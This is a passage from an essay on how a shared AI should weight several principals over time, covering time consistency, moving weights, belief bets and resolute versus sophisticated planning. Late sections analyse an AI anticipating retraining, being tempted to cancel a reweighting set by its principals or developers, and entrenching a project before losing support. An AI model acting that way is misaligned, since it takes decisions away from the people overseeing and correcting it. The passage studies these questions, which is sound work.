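| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Time consistency | $V_t(a,c) \ge V_t(a,c')$ exactly when $V_{t+1}(c) \ge V_{t+1}(c')$ |
| Time invariance | $V_t(c) \ge V_t(c')$ exactly when $V_{t+1}(c) \ge V_{t+1}(c')$ |
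| Stationarity | $V_t(a,c) \ge V_t(a,c')$ exactly when $V_t(c) \ge V_t(c')$ |

The first two conditions are the properties defined at the outset, written in symbols. Stationarity concerns only the judgments a planner makes on a single day, and requires that delaying both options by a period not change which one the planner prefers. Constantine and Patience violate it because today they prefer the ten if it is immediate, but the fifteen if both are delayed by a day.

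Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A planner who violates stationarity must therefore violate time consistency or time invariance, but not necessarily both. Jackson and Yariv assumed time invariance, so in their setting such a planner must be time-inconsistent. A planner whose ranking may depend on the date can remain consistent.

Millner and Heal point out that the experiment tested stationarity and provided little evidence about time consistency. To test time consistency, an experimenter would have to let a subject choose between two schemes, pay out the first period of the chosen one, and then ask the subject to choose again between what remained of each.

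### How the weights must move

With a weighted sum, the only thing that can change with the date is the weights. Millner and Heal work out exactly how they have to change. Suppose principal $i$ has a constant discount factor $\beta_i$ and, at date $t$, a weight $w_i(t)$. A future that starts with $a$ and continues with $c$ is worth $u_i(a) + \beta_i V_i(c)$ to this principal, where $V_i(c)$ is what the continuation will be worth to him when it begins. The AI's score for the whole future is

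$$\sum_i w_i(t)\,u_i(a) + \sum_i w_i(t)\,\beta_i V_i(c)$$

Now compare two plans that start with the same $a$. The first sum is the same for both, so at date $t$ the AI ranks the continuations by $\sum_i w_i(t)\beta_i V_i(c)$. One period later it ranks them by $\sum_i w_i(t+1)V_i(c)$. The two rankings agree if

$$w_i(t+1) \propto \beta_i\, w_i(t)$$

that is, if the AI multiplies every principal's weight by his own discount factor and then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

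The plan is also sure to hold only under this condition. If the new weights are not in these proportions, the AI's rate of exchange between two principals' utilities has changed. There is then some trade, a little more for one and a little less for the other, that it would approve on one date and reject on the next. (A valley that offers only a few projects may not contain such a trade.)

Applying the rule $t$ times gives

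$$w_i(t) = \frac{w_i(0)\,\beta_i^{\,t}}{\sum_j w_j(0)\,\beta_j^{\,t}}$$

If two principals have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 and start with equal weights, their weights after one period are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 before rescaling. Dividing each by their sum, 0.70, gives 0.357 and 0.643.

| Periods elapsed | Weight of the impatient principal (0.5) | Weight of the patient principal (0.9) |
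|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.643 |
| 2 | 0.236 | 0.764 |
| 3 | 0.146 | 0.854 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.950 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.997 |

In the valley, the starting weights of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.286 and 0.714 by year three. Finishing the wetland then scores 7.7 and converting it scores 2.7, so the AI finishes the wetland.

The shift towards B follows from the original weights and each principal's impatience, so it isn't growing favouritism or a new judgment about whose interests matter. Millner and Heal show that the moving weights are equivalent to constant weights on each principal's utility as measured from the starting date. When the AI made the plan, it multiplied A's year-three utility by 0.7 for A's weight and by an eighth for A's impatience. A's year-three weight of 0.286 is the product of those two factors, rescaled. The AI also passes the earlier test for a consistent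 change of course, because it does what it would have planned from the outset.

An auditor of a shared AI therefore can't tell from a change in the weights alone that a plan has been broken. The auditor also has to know how patient the principals are and compare the weights with the formula.

Real households seem to behave more as if their weights change over time than as if they stay fixed. Millner and Heal cite a study of family spending by Adams and colleagues, who firmly rejected a model with one discount factor and fixed weights but found considerable support for a model in which the weights change according to the formula. Adams and colleagues took this as evidence that differences in patience make households inconsistent, but under Millner and Heal's definitions it suggests that many households are consistent.

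### Ada, Bertha and the returning planner

A consistent plan is not necessarily fair, as Millner and Heal illustrate with a story about identical twins, Ada and Bertha. Both are single and childless, and they have equal wealth, but Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. When they turn 60, they inherit the fortune of a distant cousin who died without a will, and a planner gives each of them half.

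A time-consistent planner can leave the original division alone. A time-invariant planner who returns ten years later disregards the past. Ada has spent most of her money and Bertha has saved much of hers, but the planner treats the sisters as being in the same position as before, only older. So it takes some of Bertha's savings to make their holdings equal again, and Ada spends her share on fast cars while Bertha goes on saving.

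To illustrate the size of the transfer, suppose each twin inherits £100,000, the money earns no interest, and each sister's yearly utility is the logarithm of what she spends. If Ada's discount factor is 0.5 and Bertha's is 0.9, then, ignoring the end of life, Ada's best plan is to spend half of what she has left every year, and Bertha's is to spend a tenth. After ten years Ada has about £100 and Bertha about £34,900. The returning planner leaves them with about £17,500 each, so Bertha loses half her savings.

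Millner and Heal expect most people to feel that Ada should bear the consequences of her own spending and that Bertha should not be penalized for having saved. The reset also discourages saving, as the tax on capital did, if Bertha knows that the planner will return and give half of her savings to Ada.

Ada, however, got ten years of high living in return for her lost share. The formula for the weights depends on the calendar and the discount factors, not on what any principal has received. In the valley, A's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.286 over three years in which no project delivers anything. The only reason to hold A to the wetland is that A cared little about year three when the AI made the plan.

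Whether that reason is good enough depends on what A's impatience means. A may value its whole history as seen from the start, in which case a benefit in year three is a minor part of what A wants, even in year three. Or A may only look forward and, once year three arrives, care about it as much as it ever cared about anything. Millner and Heal show that A would make the same choices in both cases, so the AI cannot learn which is true by watching A. They conclude that choosing between consistency and invariance is an ethical decision that the principals' preferences do not determine.

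Millner and Heal think a reset is more plausible when the people change. A nation might find an oil field large enough to pay for public goods for generations. Some citizens want to extract the oil quickly, others want to leave plenty for their descendants, and the citizens alive in each period decide. Each generation will probably strike its own balance between these opinions, whatever balance its grandparents struck, so time invariance is the more realistic description. Millner and Heal offer this only as a prediction. As a matter of ethics, they say, one could add up the lifetime utilities of everybody who will ever live and get a consistent plan, but the living would then have to set aside their own views about how much future people should count.

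A shared AI could be in either position. Two business partners who hire it for five years resemble the twins, and have good reason to want the original terms kept. A town is formally one principal, but over fifty years new residents replace most of the old ones, and the newcomers did not share in the early benefits the town received in exchange for its later influence.

### An agent that always starts work tomorrow

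In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Silviu Pitis reached the same rule for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. His example is an agent with two objectives, work and play. Each day of play earns a reward of 0.5 from the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. Each day of work earns 0.3 from the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values with equal weight.

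| Course of action | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The agent ranks playing for one day and working every day after that highest, so it plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same table and makes the same choice. It therefore never starts work, which is the course it ranked last.

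The problem arises because engineers usually make rewards Markovian, which means that the reward depends on the present situation and action but not on how the agent got there. Pitis requires an agent that combines several objectives to rank gambles by expected utility, to be indifferent between options that are equally good by every objective, to be time-consistent, and to use a method that works for any set of objectives without ignoring any of them. His impossibility theorem states that no agent with Markovian preferences can meet all four requirements when the objectives may have different discount factors.

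In the core of the proof, an agent compares two futures that begin tomorrow. Valued from tomorrow, the futures differ by $D_1$ for one objective and $D_2$ for another. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent's own difference is $w_1D_1 + w_2D_2$. The agent can calculate today's value of that difference in two ways. Discounting each objective separately and then adding gives $w_1\beta_1D_1 + w_2\beta_2D_2$. Adding first and then applying the agent's own discount factor $\beta$ gives $\beta(w_1D_1 + w_2D_2)$. The results must be equal for all futures. If the futures differ only for the first objective, $D_2$ is zero, so $\beta = \beta_1$. Likewise, $\beta = \beta_2$ if they differ only for the second. The two objectives must therefore share a discount factor.

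Jackson and Yariv's theorem concerns streams of shared consumption that are known in advance. Pitis's theorem allows for chance and for discount factors that depend on the situation and the agent's actions, so it covers most settings in which engineers train such agents.

His solution is to let the weights depend on what has already happened. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor, which is Millner and Heal's rule again. After one day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while one more day of play followed by work scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work.

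To implement this, the agent only needs to store one extra number for each objective and update it at every step, because the history matters here only through the accumulated discounting. If the agent had to remember its entire history, the number of cases it needed to distinguish would grow exponentially with the length of that history. Pitis leaves the agent's own overall discount factor undetermined, and he warns against choosing whatever value seems to work, because he regards the choice as an ethical question.

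### The first period as dictator

Pitis shows how to make such an agent consistent, but argues against full consistency over long horizons. If a plan that was best at the start must always remain best, then the preferences of the first period determine everything afterwards. He sees this as close to what consistency means. But people's preferences change, and he doesn't think the present generation should have to carry out the wishes of its ancestors.

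Adding up every generation's preferences with positive weights gives each a say from the start, but if there is no last generation, the weights can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero. If each generation gets half the weight of the one before, for example, the first ten hold 99.9% of the total. If there is also a limit to how much anyone can gain or lose, some finite number of early generations can always outvote all the rest. Pitis considers this hardly better than a dictatorship of the first generation.

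Treating all periods exactly alike also has a drawback, because the agent can miss a gain that would harm no one. In the example of work and play, the best course that is the same every day is to work every day, which is worth 3.00. Playing on the first day only would raise the value on that day to 3.20 and leave the value on every later day at 3.00. Pitis therefore proposes two compromises, in which the first period's influence over the agent either ends after a set number of steps or fades gradually.

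The objection matters more the longer the plan runs. "Dictatorship" is a fair word for keeping the original agreement over a century, but a harsh one for keeping it over the three years of the wetland project, when the principals who accepted the original weights are still there to live with the result.

Over long periods, the consistent rule gives nearly all the weight to the most patient principal, almost regardless of the starting weights, which the principals might not expect when they agree to it. Suppose A starts with a weight of 0.99 and B with 0.01, and their discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9. B's weight overtakes A's after eight periods. An impatient principal who understood this could keep more of its later influence by overstating its patience, but the AI would then neglect the early benefits that the principal actually wants.

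## Weights that change because of evidence and weights that change because of power

A consistent plan may require the weights to move when the principals differ in their beliefs, as well as when they differ in patience. If A expects a wet decade and B expects a dry one, they can agree that the AI will favour A if the decade is wet and B if it is dry, and each will think this a good deal. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows how the weights must move in any efficient plan for such principals. A plan is efficient here if no other plan Pareto-dominates it when each principal judges the plans by his own beliefs.

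### The cake bet

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The cake will be either red or green, and neither cares which. But Alice is 90% sure it will be red, Bob is 90% sure it will be green, and each knows what the other thinks.

An even split gives each of them 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this, so both prefer it to the even split, although one of them will get nothing.

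A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this plan. The colour changes nobody's utility, so the robot has no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always halves the cake. It always gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is higher, and Bob the whole cake if her weight is lower. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of the divisions tie and the robot could choose between them by colour, but even then either Alice or Bob expects no more than 20.

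To find the weights that do work, start with the plan as a whole. Critch and Russell show that every efficient plan maximises, for some pair of starting weights, the sum

$$w_A\,E_A[u_A] + w_B\,E_B[u_B]$$

where $E_A$ is an expectation under A's beliefs and $E_B$ is one under B's. Each expectation is an average over the things the AI might observe. If $P_A(o)$ is the probability that A gave in advance to observation $o$, then what the AI does after seeing $o$ affects only this part of the sum:

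$$w_A\,P_A(o)\,E_A[u_A \mid o] + w_B\,P_B(o)\,E_B[u_B \mid o]$$

So once the AI has seen $o$, it should act as if A's weight were $w_A P_A(o)$ and B's were $w_B P_B(o)$, rescaled to sum to 1. After a series of observations, it replaces $P_A(o)$ and $P_B(o)$ with the probabilities that A and B gave to the whole series, given the AI's actions during it.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If each had been only 60% sure of their colour, the weights would have moved to 0.6 and 0.4 and the robot would have halved the cake. This is better than betting, from which each would have expected 18 instead of 20. If they had agreed about the odds, the weights would not have changed,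 so Harsanyi's fixed sum is a special case.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule for revising beliefs, under which a hypothesis gains credence in proportion to how likely it made the evidence. But here the principal who predicts better gains influence over the AI's goals as well as its forecasts.

### A change of course that belongs to the plan

This reweighting does not make the AI's plan inconsistent. The AI found its weights for a red cake by maximising the original sum separately for each possible observation, so on seeing red it does what it would have planned for that case at the start. Its response to the fault line under the dam also matched what it would have planned at the start, but its response to the unexplained swap of weights did not.

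Even the conversion of a half-built dam can be part of an efficient plan. Suppose the AI must start work in the valley this year, and a survey next year will report either a high or a low flow in the river. The flow does not affect the payoffs. A is 80% sure that it will be high, B is 80% sure that it will be low, and they start with equal weights. A high flow will therefore move the weights to 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, and a low flow will do the reverse.

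| Project begun | If the flow is high | If the flow is low | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | Finish it: (10, 2) | Convert it: (1, 7) | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Wetland | Convert it: (7, 1) | Finish it: (2, 10) | 6.0 | 8.2 |

If the AI tosses a coin to decide which project to begin, each principal expects 7.1, compared with 6.5 from the mixed scheme. Both therefore prefer the coin toss, although it has a 50% chance of ending in a conversion. When a conversion happens, both principals get less than if the AI had begun with the other project, but nobody knew in advance which project would turn out better. So a converted dam is not, by itself, proof of time inconsistency.

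The loser may still want to reopen the agreement. If the AI begins the dam and the flow is low, A gets 1. A accepted this possibility because A thought it had only a 10% chance of happening, but now that it has happened, A would gain 9 by persuading the AI to finish the dam. A also can't win anything more from this bet by keeping to the agreement. Critch and Russell say that such contracts may help negotiations succeed, provided that the principals remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled.

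### An agent on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent that follows the rule. It moves north, south, east or west across a grid called FrozenLake. Principal 1 wants it to reach a square marked 1 and believes every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach a square marked 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to the wrong neighbouring square.

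Desai and colleagues first put the agent in a world where the ice was not slippery. It set off towards goal 2. By the ninth frame it had made eight moves without slipping, and it turned towards goal 1. Principal 2's beliefs give eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, and Principal 1's give them a probability of 1. Equal starting weights would therefore have become 0.86 for Principal 1 and 0.14 for Principal 2. In a second run the ice was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so Principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2. No later observation could restore a weight of zero, so claiming to be certain is a serious risk for a principal.

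A losing principal might be tempted to end the cooperation. To measure that temptation, Desai and colleagues took each position along the agent's route and simulated 100 journeys from there under the losing principal's beliefs. Principal 2's expected reward held up until the agent turned at frame 9, then dropped sharply. Principal 1's collapsed after the first slip. The principals were software and could not leave, so the results are little evidence of what people would do.

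The paper's reviewers liked the theory more than the experiment (NeurIPS, 2018). Two of them asked for more varied tests, and one of these complained that the grid had very few states. Another reviewer doubted that human principals would insist on efficiency, because people often prefer a fair outcome to an efficient one that is unfair to them. This reviewer also pointed out that principals may be unwilling to state their beliefs, or unable to state them precisely enough for the mechanism to work.

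The cake example shows that a principal can still gain by cheating under this rule, although one reviewer suggested that the rule removes the incentive because a principal gains influence by supplying a model that predicts well. Suppose Bob reports his beliefs honestly but Alice, who is really 90% sure of red, claims to be 50% sure. If the cake is red, her weight rises to 0.25/0.30, or 0.83, and she still gets all of it. If it is green, her weight falls only to 0.25/0.70, or 0.36, which is just enough to get her half the cake instead of none. She now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27, while Bob expects 18, less than he would get from an even split.

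Critch (2017) gives an earlier version of the theorem in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* and lists this kind of misreporting among the unsolved problems. He also warns that the rule assumes a settled disagreement, in which each principal knows the other's view and has decided to keep their own. If Bob has already seen the baker's order book, Alice should treat his confidence as information about the cake. She might do better to trade him some of her weight for a look at the book than to bet against him.

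### Credences that follow the evidence

Where the principals are moral theories and the weights are credences, it seems natural for the weights to follow the evidence. Suppose the AI is unsure which of two theories, A and B, is right. The valley's payoffs to A and B now stand for what each project is worth according to each theory. The AI gives each theory a credence, and therefore a weight, of 0.5. Before building begins, it will spend a year studying the arguments. The study has a 70% chance of favouring whichever theory is right.

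By Bayes' rule, the AI's credence in the favoured theory then rises to 0.7. It can decide today to build the dam if the study favours A and the wetland if it favours B.

| Right theory | Theory the study favours | Probability | What the AI builds | Value on the right theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.35 | Dam | 10 |
| A | B | 0.15 | Wetland | 2 |
| B | A | 0.15 | Dam | 2 |
| B | B | 0.35 | Wetland | 10 |

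The plan is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 today, compared with 6.5 for the mixed scheme. When the study supports A, the dam scores 7.6 at the new credences and the mixed scheme still scores 6.5, so the AI does what it planned. In general, an AI that maximises expected value and updates by Bayes' rule will follow its plan, because it planned for each case using the credences it would have in that case.

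Such an AI cannot expect its credence to move in a particular direction, because its present credence has to equal the average of its possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities. Here, an even chance of moving to 0.7 or 0.3 gives an average of 0.5. If the AI were confident that next year's arguments would raise its credence in theory A to 0.7, it would have reason to raise it to 0.7 now.

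An expected drift in credence breaks this rule and can also make the AI abandon its plans. Suppose the AI's developers are going to retrain it on texts written mostly by supporters of theory A. The AI knows that this will raise its credence in A to 0.7 whether or not A is right. Today, with a credence of 0.5, it plans to build the mixed scheme next year, because the mixed scheme scores 6.5 and the dam scores 6. After the retraining, it builds the dam, although it has learned nothing new about dams, wetlands or ethics since it made the plan. Strotz's consumer was in the same position when he took the smaller benefit because time had passed.

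### One change of weights, two causes

Random shifts of power can also average out to zero, so the absence of drift does not show that a change of weights reflects evidence. Suppose again that the weights start at 0.5 each and move to 0.7/0.3 or 0.3/0.7 with equal chance before building begins. This time A and B are two towns, and the weights depend on which town wins a majority on the regional council.

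If the AI follows the weights, it builds the dam when A wins and the wetland when B wins. Each town then gets 10 half the time and 2 half the time, for an expected 6. The mixed scheme would give each town 6.5, so before the election both would prefer the AI to ignore the result.

| Cause of the change | What it affects | Following the weights | Mixed scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Expected payoff to A | 6 | 6.5 |
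| Power | Expected payoff to B | 6 | 6.5 |
| Evidence | Expected value on whichever theory is right | 7.6 | 6.5 |

The AI's score doesn't distinguish the two cases, because whichever project it chooses scores 7.6 at the new weights after either the election or the study. In the power case, the AI raises its score by changing both the project and the weights used to score it. The dam is worth 10 to A and 2 to B whoever wins, and the election only settles who gets the 10. In the evidence case, the AI builds the dam mainly when it is the right project.

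Many real changes fall between these extremes. If $r$ is the probability that the change favours the right theory, following it is worth $10r + 2(1 - r) = 2 + 8r$. This is 7.6 at $r = 0.7$, as in the evidence case, and 6 at $r = 0.5$, when the change has nothing to do with the truth. Following the change beats the mixed scheme only if $r$ is above 0.5625. A shift in credence that comes partly from better arguments and partly from who trained the AI can be worth following, but not if it is only slightly better than chance at favouring the right theory.

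We could estimate $r$ for a weather forecaster by counting how often the forecasts came true. Nobody can do this for moral theories, because no later observation shows which one was right. The best substitute is probably to ask whether the weights would have shifted the other way if the other theory had been right. They might have if the shift came from an honest study of the arguments, but not if it came from retraining on one side's texts.

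The principals can also bet on who will gain power, just as they can bet on the cake's colour. Suppose A and B are each 80% sure of winning the council. Each then expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 from letting the winner choose, and both prefer that to the mixed scheme. Under Critch and Russell's rule, the AI should honour the result, because for these principals the election is a bet like any other. So the objection to following power holds only if the towns roughly agree about the odds. If both put the odds at 50%, neither expects to gain from the bet, and the election only adds risk.

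### When the principals themselves change their minds

Sometimes the weights stay fixed but a principal's preferences change. Suppose A and B each have a weight of one half, and there is an even chance that B will come to prefer the dam before building starts. B would then value the dam at 10, the wetland at 2 and the mixed scheme at 6.5. The AI can build the dam if B changes and the mixed scheme otherwise, or it can build the mixed scheme either way.

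| Plan | Expected payoff to A | To B, by B's original values | To B, by whatever B values at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the dam if B comes to want it | 8.25 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Build the mixed scheme regardless | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Following the change is better for everyone by B's values at the time, but by B's original values it harms B more than it benefits A. The test for consistency doesn't help until somebody decides which set of values counts. Building the dam was part of the plan from the start if the AI's objective was always to give B whatever B would turn out to want, but it departs from the plan if the objective was to serve the values B had when the plan began.

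People disagree about this because a change of values can look like either of the other two cases. Someone who stops eating meat after reading about farming will say that he learned something. Critch offers an explanation. The weights in his theorem work as if they were the AI's credences in several packages, each combining a view of how the world works with a set of goals. As observations favour one view of the world, the AI shifts towards the goals that came with it. A person built roughly like this might feel that he was finding the answer to a moral question. But Critch calls the link between the facts and the goals a fiction introduced for mathematical convenience, so a principal who was right about the cake's colour hasn't shown that he deserves the cake.

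B's new taste for the dam may instead result from A's advertising, or from the AI steering B towards whatever is easiest to deliver. Treating the change as a discovery would then reward the party that caused it. It seems reasonable to ask whether B would have approved of the process in advance. Most people would want an adviser to respect conclusions they reach by thinking a matter over, but few would want it to respect the effects of a campaign to wear them down. Asking this gives clear answers in extreme cases, but B may have had no earlier view about a gradual change that comes from growing older or living beside the river.

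Pitis's objection to the dictatorship of the first period applies here too. If the original values always prevail, then at sixty B has to live by the preferences B had at thirty.

### Votes taken one at a time

Bayesian updating keeps a plan consistent when the AI adds up expected values. A moral parliament bargains and votes instead, and Newberry and Ord conceded that it can miss trades. This remains a problem even when the parliament's credences change for good reasons. In 2014 the computer engineer Wei Dai wrote a post about astronomical waste, the value lost if humanity is slow to spread through space or never does so. A commenter on the post raised the objection about missed trades against a parliament that decides only the next action, with a fresh distribution of votes each time.

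Suppose two votes are coming up. Theory A's delegates control the first and theory B's delegates control the second, because the credences shift in between. Each side values getting its way at 1 on the vote it controls and at 10 on the other.

| What the delegates do | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Each side gets its way on the vote it controls | 1 | 1 |
| Each side gives way on the vote it controls | 10 | 10 |

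If the parliament holds the votes separately, A's delegates have no reason to give way on the first, and by the second they have nothing left to offer. The result is (1, 1), although (10, 10) was available.

An AI that maximised a weighted sum would avoid this trap under most weights. On the first vote, B's stake of 10 outweighs A's stake of 1 unless A's weight is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If the weights started at 0.7 and 0.3 and then swapped, the same kind of AI that wrecked the dam would get both votes right. A weighted sum counts how much each side cares, whereas in the parliament that Newberry and Ord describe, a theory's number of delegates depends on credence alone, so a theory cannot gain influence overall by declaring everything enormously important. Strength of feeling can affect the outcome only through bargaining, and delegates can bargain only over the issues before them. Newberry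 and Ord regard this weakness as closely linked to the parliament's protection against fanatical theories.

### One bargain for every future

The same commenter suggested that the delegates could bargain once, over policies that include a branch for every way the credences might change, with each branch weighted by its probability. He leaned towards this version but admitted that it is even messier than the original.

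It does recover the missed trades. A's delegates can promise the first vote in exchange for the second because both are negotiated at the same time, provided that B's delegates keep their side when the second vote comes. More surprisingly, it handles both kinds of reweighting in the valley correctly, without anyone having to decide which is which.

Whether the delegates accept a policy of building the dam if the weights move towards A and the wetland if they move towards B depends on why the weights move. If the cause is a year of study, a delegate who is convinced of either theory expects the study to favour that theory with a probability of 0.7. Each side then expects 7.6, so both accept the policy. If the cause is an election that everybody considers even, each side expects 6, and they settle on the mixed scheme. In effect the delegates are applying Critch and Russell's rule, with the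 theories as the principals and the study as the cake. The argument assumes that each theory's supporters think honest inquiry is more likely to vindicate them. That is plausible for many theories, though some people hold moral views that they don't expect argument to support.

The obvious drawback is the size of the agreement. If the credences can move in two directions after each of 20 decisions, the delegates have to agree on what to do after about a million histories. They could settle for a few broad rules, such as following new credences when choosing new projects but finishing any project that is more than half built. This would capture some of the gains, and real constitutions work roughly this way. Newberry and Ord recommend convening the parliament for decisions with significant moral stakes and fairly well-defined options, and they leave open when it should repeal a policy it has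 already adopted.

A single bargain also leaves out any theory that nobody has thought of yet. A convincing theory devised ten years later would have had no delegates at the bargain, and the existing delegates would have had no reason to reserve any influence for it. They could set some aside for future theories, but they would have to guess how much to save and what those theories would be.

The hardest problem is deciding when the bargain takes place, because the result depends on what the delegates don't yet know. Dai's post gives an extreme example, in which some delegates care about filling the universe with good lives and others care about matters closer to home. If they bargained before knowing how much a civilisation could achieve in our universe, the first group would gladly trade its votes in a small universe for votes in a vast one, where far more would be at stake. Dai then supposes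 that our universe is one of the smaller ones. The delegates who care about astronomical waste have traded away their votes here, so the parliament should largely ignore it. Yet Dai still cares about astronomical waste, and he asks whether he should act as if the deal had been made.

If the delegates had met a day after learning the size of the universe, there would have been no such trade, and those who care about astronomical waste would have kept their votes. The parliamentary model doesn't specify which meeting date is correct. An early date allows more trades that everyone expects to gain from, but it binds people to deals they never made. A and B did agree to their survey bet before the river was measured, so the AI has a much better reason to hold the loser to it.

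## How an AI plans when it expects its weights to change

The AI that began the dam and later converted it was a naive planner, which did not expect its weights to change. Suppose instead that it knows from the start that its weights of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B will swap next year, halfway through construction. It could then choose a project it will still want to finish after the swap, or it could finish whatever it starts, no matter what its weights become.

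In *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976), the economist Peter Hammond illustrated the difference that foresight makes with the example of a potential addict, who would most like to try a drug and then stop, but will no longer want to stop once he has tried it. A naive planner tries the drug and becomes an addict. A sophisticated planner foresees the choices it will make under its new preferences and plans around them, so it never tries the drug. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defended the resolute planner, which carries out its original plan even when its current preferences favour something else, so it tries the drug and then stops.

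### Working backwards from the last choice

A sophisticated planner finds its plan by backward induction, which has four steps.

1. Take the last date on which the AI has a choice, and list the situations it could be in by then.
2. In each situation, find the option that scores highest at the weights the AI will have on that date. Assume that it will take that option.
3. Go back one date. Score each option at that date's weights, using the outcome it will really lead to and not the best outcome it could lead to.
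4. Repeat until the present.

In the valley example, the AI makes decisions at only two dates, today and next year. Next year, at weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it would convert a half-built dam, just as the naive planner did. It would finish a half-made wetland, because finishing scores 7.6 and converting scores 2.8. Starting the dam today would therefore end with 1 for A and 7 for B, which is worth 2.8 at today's weights. At the same weights, starting the wetland is worth 4.4 and the mixed scheme is worth 6.5, so the AI builds the mixed scheme.

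| Planner | What it does | Payoffs to A and B | Score at the first weights | Score at the later weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Begins the dam and converts it | 1 and 7 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Sophisticated | Builds the mixed scheme | 6.5 and 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Resolute | Begins the dam and finishes it | 10 and 2 | 7.6 | 4.4 |

The sophisticated planner does better than the naive one under both sets of weights, although B alone is slightly better off with the naive planner, because of its mistake. The resolute planner does best of the three under the first weights and worst under the later ones.

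When the AI isn't sure that the swap will happen, its best plan depends on the probability $p$ of a swap. At today's weights, starting the dam is worth $7.6(1-p) + 2.8p = 7.6 - 4.8p$, which is more than the mixed scheme's 6.5 only if $p$ is below about 0.23. The threshold is low because starting the dam loses 3.7 if the swap happens, while building the mixed scheme loses only 1.1 if it doesn't. Even a fairly small chance of a swap is therefore a reason to give up the project that the present weights favour.

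### For and against resolute choice

A sophisticated planner takes its later choices as given and plans around them. Sometimes this makes it reject a plan that would have been better for everybody. Suppose the AI could also combine a dam with a wetland, for payoffs of 9 to A and 8 to B. Halfway through, it could divert the rest of the money to the wetland, which would give A 3 and B 11. At the later weights, diverting scores 8.6 and finishing scores 8.3, so the AI would divert. The sophisticated planner foresees this, and the diverted scheme is worth only 5.4 at today's weights, so it builds the mixed scheme instead and each principal gets 6.5.

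A resolute planner finishes the combined scheme and delivers 9 and 8, so both principals gain. At the later weights, this outcome still scores 8.3, compared with 6.5 for the mixed scheme. The sophisticated planner forgoes this improvement because it expects that it would later abandon the combined scheme for a gain of 0.3.

The philosophers who defend resoluteness argue from cases like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and the recipient can keep it without drinking. But someone who knows he will have no reason to drink tomorrow probably can't form the intention tonight, so he doesn't get the money. McClennen and David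 Gauthier conclude that a rational person acts on whichever way of deciding serves him best, even when a particular act it requires does him no good, so he should drink the toxin.

A shared AI faced a similar problem in the joint project. B would contribute only if the AI was going to divide the yield evenly later, when its weights would favour A. A sophisticated AI can foresee that it will not divide the yield evenly, but foreseeing this does not get B to contribute. A resolute AI would divide it evenly, and if B knows this, the project goes ahead.

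Many people find it absurd to drink the toxin once the money is in the bank, and they reject the theory for recommending it. Reweighting adds another difficulty, because the argument for keeping to a plan that one did well to adopt assumes that the planner who adopted it and the planner who carries it out want the same things in the long run. This hardly matters for the combined scheme, which, once finished, scores higher than what a sophisticated planner would have built, even at the later weights. It matters a great deal for the dam, which scores 4.4 at the later weights when finished, below the mixed scheme at 6.5 and even the conversion at 5.2. Being resolute about the dam simply means following the first weights over the later ones, and that needs some further defence, such as an agreement that B entered into knowingly.

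Michael Bratman, another defender of planning, offers a different test. He thinks a planner should take seriously how it will see matters when the plan is over, and should not usually make changes it will regret. This works well for the person who keeps spending his retirement savings, because he will be sorry later. In the valley, the test protects the plan to build the dam only if the change in weights is temporary. If the weights stay at 0.3 and 0.7, the AI will never come to prefer a finished dam to the conversion, so it will not regret converting. If the weights later return to 0.7 and 0.3, the conversion will score 2.8 and a finished dam would have scored 7.6, so by Bratman's test the AI should keep building.

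In later work, Bratman suggests that a planner may face pressure to change its current preferences so that keeping to the plan no longer goes against them. For a shared AI, that would amount to cancelling the reweighting, and so taking over a decision that belonged to its principals or its developers.

### Entrenching a project before losing the weight behind it

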